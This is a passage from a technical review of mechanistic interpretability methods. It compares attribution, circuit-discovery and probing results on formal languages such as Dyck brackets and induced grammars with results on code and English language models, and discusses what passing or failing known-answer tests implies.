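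recovery = 1 − (L_restored − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full),

where each L is the model's average prediction loss. Recovery is 1 if the weight matters only in the places described. They also restored the weight everywhere else, which should achieve little, and rejected any description that covered more than half of all positions.

On new text, about 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from the sparse Python model had descriptions that passed reliably, compared with 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. Those two models differ in many ways besides sparsity. In a fairer comparison between two models with the same architecture and training stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity seems to help, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no description that passed. The descriptions also specify only when a weight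 matters, not what it contributes.

### Judging generated code from the inside

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether code was correct from a model's internal computation. Gemma-2-2B wrote solutions to simple programming problems in Python, Java and C++. For each line, the team used transcoders to build an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly the active features influence one another and the next token. They then trained a classifier on summary statistics of each graph, such as its size, its density and the share of influence that the transcoders could not explain, to predict whether the line was correct.

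The classifier's AUC was 79.9% for Python, 68.1% for Java and 72.2% for C++, where guessing scores 50%. Methods that use the model's confidence or simpler measures of its activations reached at most 59.1%.

The correct answers in this study came from another language model, GPT-4o, which judged each program line by line, rather than from running the code. Tests can show that a whole program fails, but usually not which line is to blame. The labels therefore lacked the exactness that makes code attractive. GPT-4o was also instructed to count every line after a wrong one as wrong. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labeled "wrong", and a classifier could exploit anything in the graph that indicates a line's position in the program. This might help explain why the AUC rose to nearly 92% for longer programs.

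The classifier may also detect hard problems instead of faulty reasoning. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe can predict correctness from the prompt alone, before the model has written any code.

He and colleagues describe the signals as shared between languages, but classifiers trained on one language and tested on another scored only 53.2% to 62.2%. Their causal evidence is a single example. The model had written a binary search with the line `high = mid`, which can cause an endless loop. When the team switched off one feature, the model wrote `high = mid - 1`, which is correct. They did not report how often such repairs work, or how often switching off a random feature would also fix the code.

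### How prompts and search settings change the answer

Even when the labels are beyond dispute, the result can depend on the details of the experiment. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, studied why code models tend to write Python when nobody specifies a language. They looked for a small group of components behind this habit in ten models, with Rust, C# and PHP as the alternatives. Their measure was

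Δ = P(keywords of the other language) − P(Python keywords),

where P is the total probability that the model gives to those keywords as the next token. For Rust, for example, the keywords include `fn`, and for Python they include `def`. The team computed Δ on pairs of prompts that were equivalent except that one was in Python and the other in the alternative language. The difference between the two values, which can't exceed 2, was their measure of language preference.

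In the main set of prompts, a label names the language, an example function follows, and the label then appears again, so the next token has to begin a function. The preference on these prompts was about 1.6. It fell to about 0.01 when Kumar and colleagues tested the same models on pairs of real functions, because those functions ended at places where no keyword was likely to come next.

Neither figure is strong evidence about the habit itself. In the first set, both prompts state the language, so a high score mostly shows that the model follows the label. Kumar and colleagues also tried ten plain requests that mention no language, such as one for a function that adds two numbers, which are closer to what a programmer would encounter. The effect was much weaker with these requests. Δ averaged between −0.39 and 0.08, depending on the model and the alternative language, and favoured Python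 in 12 of 15 settings.

The circuit search was just as sensitive. It ablated each attention head and MLP, kept those that mattered most, and built a circuit from them. Copying this circuit's activations from the other language's prompt into the Python prompt should make the model favour the other language. The team counted the habit as localised if the circuit did significantly better than 30 random groups of components of the same size. Of 15 settings, 1 passed when the search could keep 12 components and 6 passed when it could keep 40. Only one setting passed both times.

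Most of the effects were small, which suggests a more cautious count. The circuit changed Δ by less than 0.07 in four of the six settings and made the model favour the other language in only one of the six. With a required change of at least 0.1, none of the 15 settings would have passed with 12 components, and two would have passed with 40. The 64 prompt pairs also came from only four functions, so they are less independent than a significance test requires.

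In a few settings, copying the activations made the model significantly more likely to write Python. This is weak evidence for a circuit that suppresses the other language, because in every such case the search had failed to find a small circuit and had returned all of its candidates, including late components that disrupt the model whichever language their activations come from. Kumar and colleagues recommend that researchers always report the size of the circuit they found and repeat the search with several limits on the number of components, as they would repeat training with several random seeds.

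## The same methods on formal and on natural language

A method that works on brackets or Python may still fail on English. The most direct test is to apply it to both and compare the results. Few studies have done this, and the clearest example concerns methods that score pairs of inputs.

### Scoring pairs of symbols

Ordinary input attribution gives each symbol a single score, which can't show whether the symbol matters by itself or only in combination with another. In a bracket string, for example, whether `]` is correct depends on its partner. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, therefore compared methods that score every pair of symbols. Most of these methods replace symbols and observe how the network's output f changes. The basic measure for symbols i and j is

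f(both kept) − f(only i kept) − f(only j kept) + f(neither kept).

This is zero if the effect of each symbol doesn't depend on whether the other has been replaced. Suppose a network outputs 1 for correctly nested strings and 0 for all others, and the replacement for each bracket is the equivalent bracket of the other type. In the string `([])`, the partners `[` and `]` interact more strongly than `(` and `[`:

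| Pair | Both kept | Only the first kept | Only the second kept | Neither kept | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[` and `]` | `([])` 1 | `([))` 0 | `((])` 0 | `(())` 1 | 2 |
| `(` and `[` | `([])` 1 | `((])` 0 | `[[])` 0 | `[(])` 0 | 1 |

The Shapley interaction index (SII) averages this measure over different choices of other symbols to replace. The Shapley–Taylor index (STII) weights those choices differently. Group ablation only compares the original output with the output after replacing both symbols. Archipelago instead measures the effect of keeping only a chosen group of symbols. Integrated Hessians use second derivatives to measure how the network's sensitivity to one symbol changes as another changes.

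Jumelet and Zuidema trained small LSTMs to distinguish correct strings from copies with an error, until the networks reached 100% accuracy on both training and test strings. They argue that a network can reach perfect accuracy only if it relies on the rules of the grammar, so a faithful method should give high scores to symbols that the grammar links.

This argument has a gap for Dyck-2, because a network could get every string right by counting the opening and closing brackets of each type, without checking how they nest. Each incorrect string differed from a correct one by a single changed bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of at least one type.

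### Ranking the true partner

To grade a method, Jumelet and Zuidema checked how highly it ranked each bracket's partner. Their average relative rank is

ARR = average over linked pairs (i, j) of rank(i, j) / (N − 1),

where N is the length of the string. The rank is the position of j among the scores for i, from 0 for the weakest to N − 1 for the strongest. Suppose a method gives `([])` these scores:

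| | `(` | `[` | `]` | `)` | Rank of the partner | Relative rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.9** | 3 | 1 |
| `[` | 0.3 | 0.1 | **0.5** | 0.6 | 2 | 2/3 |
| `]` | 0.2 | **0.5** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |
| `)` | **0.9** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |

The partners' scores are in bold. The method wrongly links `[` more strongly to `)` than to `]`, so the ARR is (1 + 2/3 + 1 + 1)/4, or about 0.92. Random scores would give about 0.5.

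Much depends on what replaces a symbol, which researchers call the baseline. Jumelet and Zuidema's options included:

- **Zeros:** a vector of zeros.
- **Other type:** the equivalent bracket of the other type, as in the example above.
- **Correct strings:** symbols from a correct string, with the scores averaged over many such strings.
- **Separate:** symbols drawn one at a time according to how common they are.
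- **Joint:** symbols drawn together from the training data, regardless of which symbols remain.
- **Fitted:** symbols drawn together from strings that also contain the remaining symbols.

These are the ARR scores on Dyck-2:

| Method | Zeros | Other type | Correct strings | Separate | Joint | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.822 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
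| SII | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| STII | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | – | – | – |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | – | – | – |

The perfect scores make it unlikely that the network was only counting. A counting network accepts both `[(])` and `(())`, so with the other-type baseline it would often treat a bracket's partner the same as another closing bracket of the same type. The methods could rank the partner first every time only if the network distinguished the two.

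However, these methods mostly change inputs and observe outputs. Any network that recognises Dyck-2 would produce roughly the same scores with the other-type baseline, whether it uses a stack or uniform attention. The test therefore shows whether a method recovers the rule a network follows, but not whether it recovers how the network applies that rule.

The best settings also varied between formal languages. For a language of strings whose first two symbols are identical, Integrated Hessians scored 1.00 with replacements from correct strings and 0.31 with replacements from incorrect strings, while Archipelago scored 0.24 and 1.00 respectively. On palindromes, three methods scored at least 0.999 with replacements from correct strings, which had not been the best choice for Dyck-2. Replacing with zeros worked badly on palindromes too, with no method scoring above 0.51.

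### From brackets to English sentences

Jumelet and Zuidema then tried the methods on RoBERTa, after training it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. The sentences came from CoLA, which includes sentences with errors of syntax, word form or meaning. RoBERTa was good at this but not perfect. Its judgements had a correlation of about 0.70 with the correct ones.

English has no exact equivalent of a bracket's partner, so they used a dependency tree, which links each word except the main one to a parent. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", the parent of "sugar" is "mixed" and the parent of "butter" is "into". A parser supplied the trees, and the ARR measured how highly each method ranked a word's parent. One of the baselines was the padding token, which fills unused space at the end of an input:

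| Method | Zeros | Joint | Separate | Padding token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.491 | 0.518 | 0.757 |
| SII | 0.746 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.668 |
| STII | 0.741 | 0.658 | 0.704 | 0.708 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | – | – | 0.516 |

For all three methods tested with both baselines, joint replacements beat zeros by a wide margin on Dyck-2, but zeros did better on English. With zeros, group ablation was the best of the four methods on Dyck-2 and SII the worst, but SII was the best on English. A researcher who had used Dyck-2 to choose a method and baseline would have made a poor choice for RoBERTa, at least by this measure.

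Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that either results on formal languages don't predict results on natural language, or they do and RoBERTa relies on dependency structure less than expected. In the second case, the methods that did well on brackets may have given parents low scores because parents matter less to RoBERTa, and the higher scores with zeros would be misleading.

We can't decide between these readings without knowing what RoBERTa does, which is why researchers turned to formal languages. The available evidence is weak. Sentences with a higher ARR were only slightly more likely to get a favourable judgement from RoBERTa, with a correlation of 0.14. Even at the best score, 0.757, about three other words would rank ahead of the parent in a 14-word sentence. Scores well above 0.5 don't prove that RoBERTa uses the tree, because a word's parent in English is often right next to it, so a method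 that favoured neighbouring words would also beat chance.

The two tests differ in more than language. The bracket networks were tiny LSTMs, although Jumelet and Zuidema saw similar results with small transformers. RoBERTa is much larger and had been trained on a huge amount of text before CoLA. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that a vector of zeros may be a more neutral input for RoBERTa. If so, the reversal reflects RoBERTa's embeddings, and a large enough transformer trained on brackets might show it too. The joint replacements for English were also crude, since they came from word counts in a sample of books and ignored the rest of the sentence.

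Jumelet and Zuidema point out that nobody has shown that results for small, controlled networks hold for very large models. They call this the Attribution Generalisation problem. They consider it premature to conclude that artificial tasks can't predict behaviour on more complex ones, and recommend studying which properties of a task matter. An agreement task like the one Sharma and colleagues built from templates could help, because the subject determines the correct verb, so a method that gave the subject a low score would be hard to defend.

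### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

A method that works on familiar data can also fail on unfamiliar data from the same language. Friedman and colleagues simplified a bracket network by compressing its queries and keys, and separately by grouping similar queries and keys into clusters and replacing each one with the centre of its cluster. Both simplifications changed the network's predictions mainly on unfamiliar bracket patterns, and both made the original network look worse at generalising than it was.

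Another simplification had the opposite effect. The attention head in the second layer normally gives almost all its weight to one bracket, so the team gave that bracket all the weight. This made little difference on strings of familiar depth, even when the patterns were new. On more deeply nested strings, the simplified network did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. The original sometimes attended most to the correct bracket but put too much weight on others, and the simplification removed this error. A researcher who described the head as "attending to the last unmatched bracket" would therefore overestimate how well the network handles greater depth.

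Friedman and colleagues repeated the compression on transformers that predict the next character in Java functions. They compressed one attention head at a time and measured how often the network still made the same prediction, counting only characters that the original network predicted correctly. The compressed and original networks agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, so the problem was not specific to brackets.

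However, the bracket results did not predict where the problem would appear. Deeper nesting caused trouble in Dyck strings but no noticeable gap in Java. Friedman and colleagues suggest that human-written code contains other contextual clues that help predict a bracket's type. The gap between programming languages was larger for closing brackets and repeated names, which require the network to look up something specific, than for spaces and keywords. In the most extreme case, compressing a single head that helps copy repeated names reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages.

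These networks were small, and the study didn't include English. Its results give researchers a reason to test every simplified description on unfamiliar data, but they don't show which kind will expose a description's faults.

### A grammar taken from real text

One way to narrow the gap is to make the artificial language more like English. Jumelet and Zuidema, in *Transparency at the Source* (2023), used software to derive a PCFG from 500,000 parsed sentences from books. A simple grammar can record that "dog" is a noun and "bark" a verb, but not that dogs are more likely to bark than cats. The software therefore split the grammar's categories into narrower ones whenever this made the original sentences sufficiently more probable. The 96 categories became 718, and the final grammar had about 2.5 million rules and 54,497 distinct tokens.

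They generated 7.5 million sentences from this grammar and trained several small transformers on them. Because the grammar assigns an exact probability to every word, they could calculate how well a perfect model would do. They measured this with perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(wᵢ | context)),

which is 100 if the model is as uncertain as it would be when choosing among 100 equally likely words. The table compares the minimum for each task with the score of the best model, and with that of a model with the same architecture trained on the original sentences:

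| Task | Minimum for the generated text | Best model on the generated text | Model on the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a hidden word | 63.9 | 71.1 | 41.1 |
| Predict the next word | 183.1 | 192.8 | 115.0 |

The models' uncertainty came close to the minimum possible for the generated text, whereas nobody can calculate that minimum for English. But even a perfect model of the generated text would be less certain than an ordinary model trained on far fewer sentences of the original text. Real sentences must therefore contain many clues that the grammar doesn't capture, despite its millions of rules. The generated text matched the original in other respects, such as how word frequency falls from common words to rare ones.

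The loss of these clues may also affect what interpretability methods find. Jumelet and Zuidema trained a probe to read each word's part of speech and tested it on words it had not seen in training, so it couldn't memorise them. Its accuracy was about 90% and stayed high through the upper layers. In BERT, the same information becomes harder to read in the upper layers, which seem to encode the meaning of the sentence instead. They attribute the difference to the artificial text, in which syntax matters more. If they are right, a probe can work on both kinds of text, but researchers can't assume that it will find a variable in the same layers for both.

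The probe also did worse where the model's predictions were further from the true probabilities. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that a competent model has to represent parts of speech. That conclusion is too strong, because they didn't intervene on the activations, and some words may be harder for both the model and the probe.

They see evaluating attribution and probing methods as perhaps the most important use for this set-up, but they did not run their pair-scoring methods on it. Doing so would show whether zeros start to outperform other baselines as the text becomes more like English.

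### Attention heads that learned brackets first

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) tested whether mechanisms from formal languages play any part in processing English. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, they trained a transformer with 160 million parameters first on Shuffle-64, a language in which brackets of 64 types may cross, and then on English web text. The Shuffle-64 training improved the model's predictions of English. In a model with a billion parameters, it reduced the amount of English text needed to reach the same performance by about a third.

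To find out whether the model reused what it had learned from brackets, Hu and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. After the training on brackets, they removed half of the attention heads in a way that harmed bracket prediction as little as possible, and noted which heads were left.
2. They returned to the complete model and trained it on English.
3. They kept only the heads noted in step 1 and replaced the outputs of the others with averages.
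4. They compared the result with keeping a random half of the heads, and with keeping only the half they had removed in step 1.

The heads that mattered for brackets did significantly better than either alternative at predicting English and judging grammar. The grammar test used pairs such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", where only the first is grammatical. Performance fell more on word forms than on syntax and meaning, so these heads seem especially relevant to sentence structure. They didn't match the full model, so other heads matter too.

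This is better evidence of a connection between brackets and English than similar attention patterns would be. But a head can keep its importance while changing what it does, and the English training could have changed every weight. The heads might also have been important because of their position in the network, regardless of the training on brackets. Applying the same selection to a model trained only on English would test this.

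Even if the heads serve the same function in both languages, the result applies to a model that learned brackets first. A model trained only on English may never develop such heads. The experiment therefore supports using brackets to study some aspects of syntax, but it provides little evidence about which interpretability methods will work on English.

### Known circuits beside language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of test in one benchmark. For circuit discovery, it uses four language models and four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark plots the faithfulness of each method's circuits against their size. The score is the area between this curve and a line at 1, which represents the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best. The benchmark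 also includes one network from InterpBench, whose known circuit is used to check whether each method found the right edges.

Some of the main results agree with Gupta and colleagues' earlier ranking on 16 InterpBench networks:

| Comparison | InterpBench networks | MIB |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) with and without integrated gradients | EAP was much worse than ACDC; the version with integrated gradients was not detectably worse | the version with integrated gradients beat EAP and most other methods |
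| Learning which edges to keep | only slightly worse than ACDC | one method of this kind performed well |

MIB also found that replacing activations with those from other inputs worked better than the other common choices. This matches Conmy and colleagues' results on trained networks.

This agreement is encouraging, particularly for integrated gradients, but the scores measure different things. The InterpBench score measures whether a method finds the edges of a known circuit, while the language-model score measures whether the circuit it finds reproduces the model's behaviour. Geng and colleagues showed that scores of the second kind can rank circuits wrongly. The comparison also includes only one InterpBench network, which is too few to show whether the rankings generally match.

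The benchmark's other part tests methods for locating where a model encodes a variable that researchers specify in advance, such as the digit carried in an addition. Methods are scored by interchange intervention accuracy. The best method overall was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses interchange interventions to learn a suitable rotation of the activations. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons, except for one variable in one model, and their results varied widely.

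Sparse autoencoders had also done worse than supervised probes on board games and planted features, so this weakness seems to carry over to language models. The size of the gap is harder to judge because DAS is trained on the same type of intervention used for scoring, while a sparse autoencoder is trained without any information about the variable.

Researchers improved on these results in a later competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that successful approaches to circuit discovery included combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. It also reports that non-linear methods substantially improved results for finding variables. The gains from non-linear methods need careful checking, because Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any algorithm appear to match a network. A formal task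 would be a good place to check, since researchers could give the same methods a deliberately wrong algorithm and see whether they still score well.

### What a pass is worth

Lindner and colleagues, and Thurnherr and Scheurer, defend tests with known answers as a minimum requirement. Their argument is a reason to distrust methods that fail, but a method that passes may still not work on a language model.

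A little probability shows how much each outcome should count. Let R mean that a method is reliable on language models, and U that it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the method is reliable by

P(pass | R) / P(pass | U),

and a failure multiplies them by P(fail | R) / P(fail | U). The following figures are invented:

| Type of test | Reliable methods that pass | Unreliable methods that pass | Effect of a pass on the odds | Effect of a failure on the odds |
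|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 90% | 60% | × 1.5 | × 0.25 |
| Test on an unusual network | 50% | 40% | × 1.25 | × 0.83 |
| Hard but fair test | 80% | 10% | × 8 | × 0.22 |

Passing a test is weak evidence that a method is reliable if many unreliable methods also pass. The many one-step tasks in InterpBench are probably easy enough for this to happen. Passing is stronger evidence if plausible but wrong methods would fail.

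Some successes on formal languages can't transfer to natural language. The best baseline for Dyck-2 replaced each bracket with one of the other type, and English words have no such counterpart. In other cases, the target has features that the test lacks. For example, Gemini did best at describing InterpBench components but worst on Llama's addition circuit, which has redundant parts.

Another objection is that findings about small networks may not apply to large ones. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that such findings transfer only if similar features and circuits appear in different models, a property called universality. Without universality, researchers would have to study each model and task separately.

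This objection applies more to findings than to methods. A method can work on two networks with completely different circuits, as long as both have the properties it depends on. For example, activation patching doesn't require a language model to match brackets, but it can miss a component if another one compensates for it. Researchers therefore need to know which properties a method depends on and whether the language model has them.

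### What a failure is worth

A failure on an easy test is strong evidence against a method only if reliable methods rarely fail that test. Critics argue that reliable methods may fail such tests quite often because the test networks are unusual. With the invented figures for an unusual network, a failure hardly changes the odds that a method is reliable.

Several cases support the critics. Zeros seemed to be a poor baseline on three formal languages but did well on RoBERTa. Miller and colleagues showed that ACDC seemed to fail on compiled networks only because researchers had graded it against the wrong edges. The very small gradients in InterpBench networks may also have unfairly disadvantaged some methods.

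But some failures appeared on both artificial tasks and natural language, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them just because some of the test networks were artificial. Integrated Hessians did worse than the best methods on Dyck-2 and had the lowest scores on English. Sparse autoencoders fell behind supervised methods on planted features, board games and language models.

How much a method's failure on a formal language matters for natural language depends on why it failed. Hao, for example, traced the failure of gradient methods on a handwritten bracket network to saturated units. This is a concern for researchers using gradients on a language model to the extent that its units are also saturated, which they can measure. If the cause is unknown, a failure is a reason to investigate before relying on the method, but not proof that it will fail elsewhere.

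Defenders reply that researchers can make the test networks more realistic. Gupta and colleagues present InterpBench as a way to have both a known circuit and realistic weights. It improves on compiled networks. However, researchers can't be sure which algorithm a network learns through ordinary training, and forcing it to learn a particular one may make the network unusual. Realistic weights don't rule this out, since a network can have a normal-looking distribution of weights and still lack the backup components and overlapping features of a language model.

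More realistic text doesn't remove the trade-off either. The grammar in *Transparency at the Source* produces sentences much closer to English than bracket strings are, but the mechanism of a model trained on these sentences is still unknown.

Changing one thing at a time would be more informative. For example, researchers could train the same transformer on brackets, on text from the induced grammar and on English, and then train larger versions on each. If zeros became a good baseline as the model grew, regardless of the language, model size would be the likely cause. If this happened only on English, the likely cause would be the language. Either result would help researchers decide which failures on small networks they can discount.
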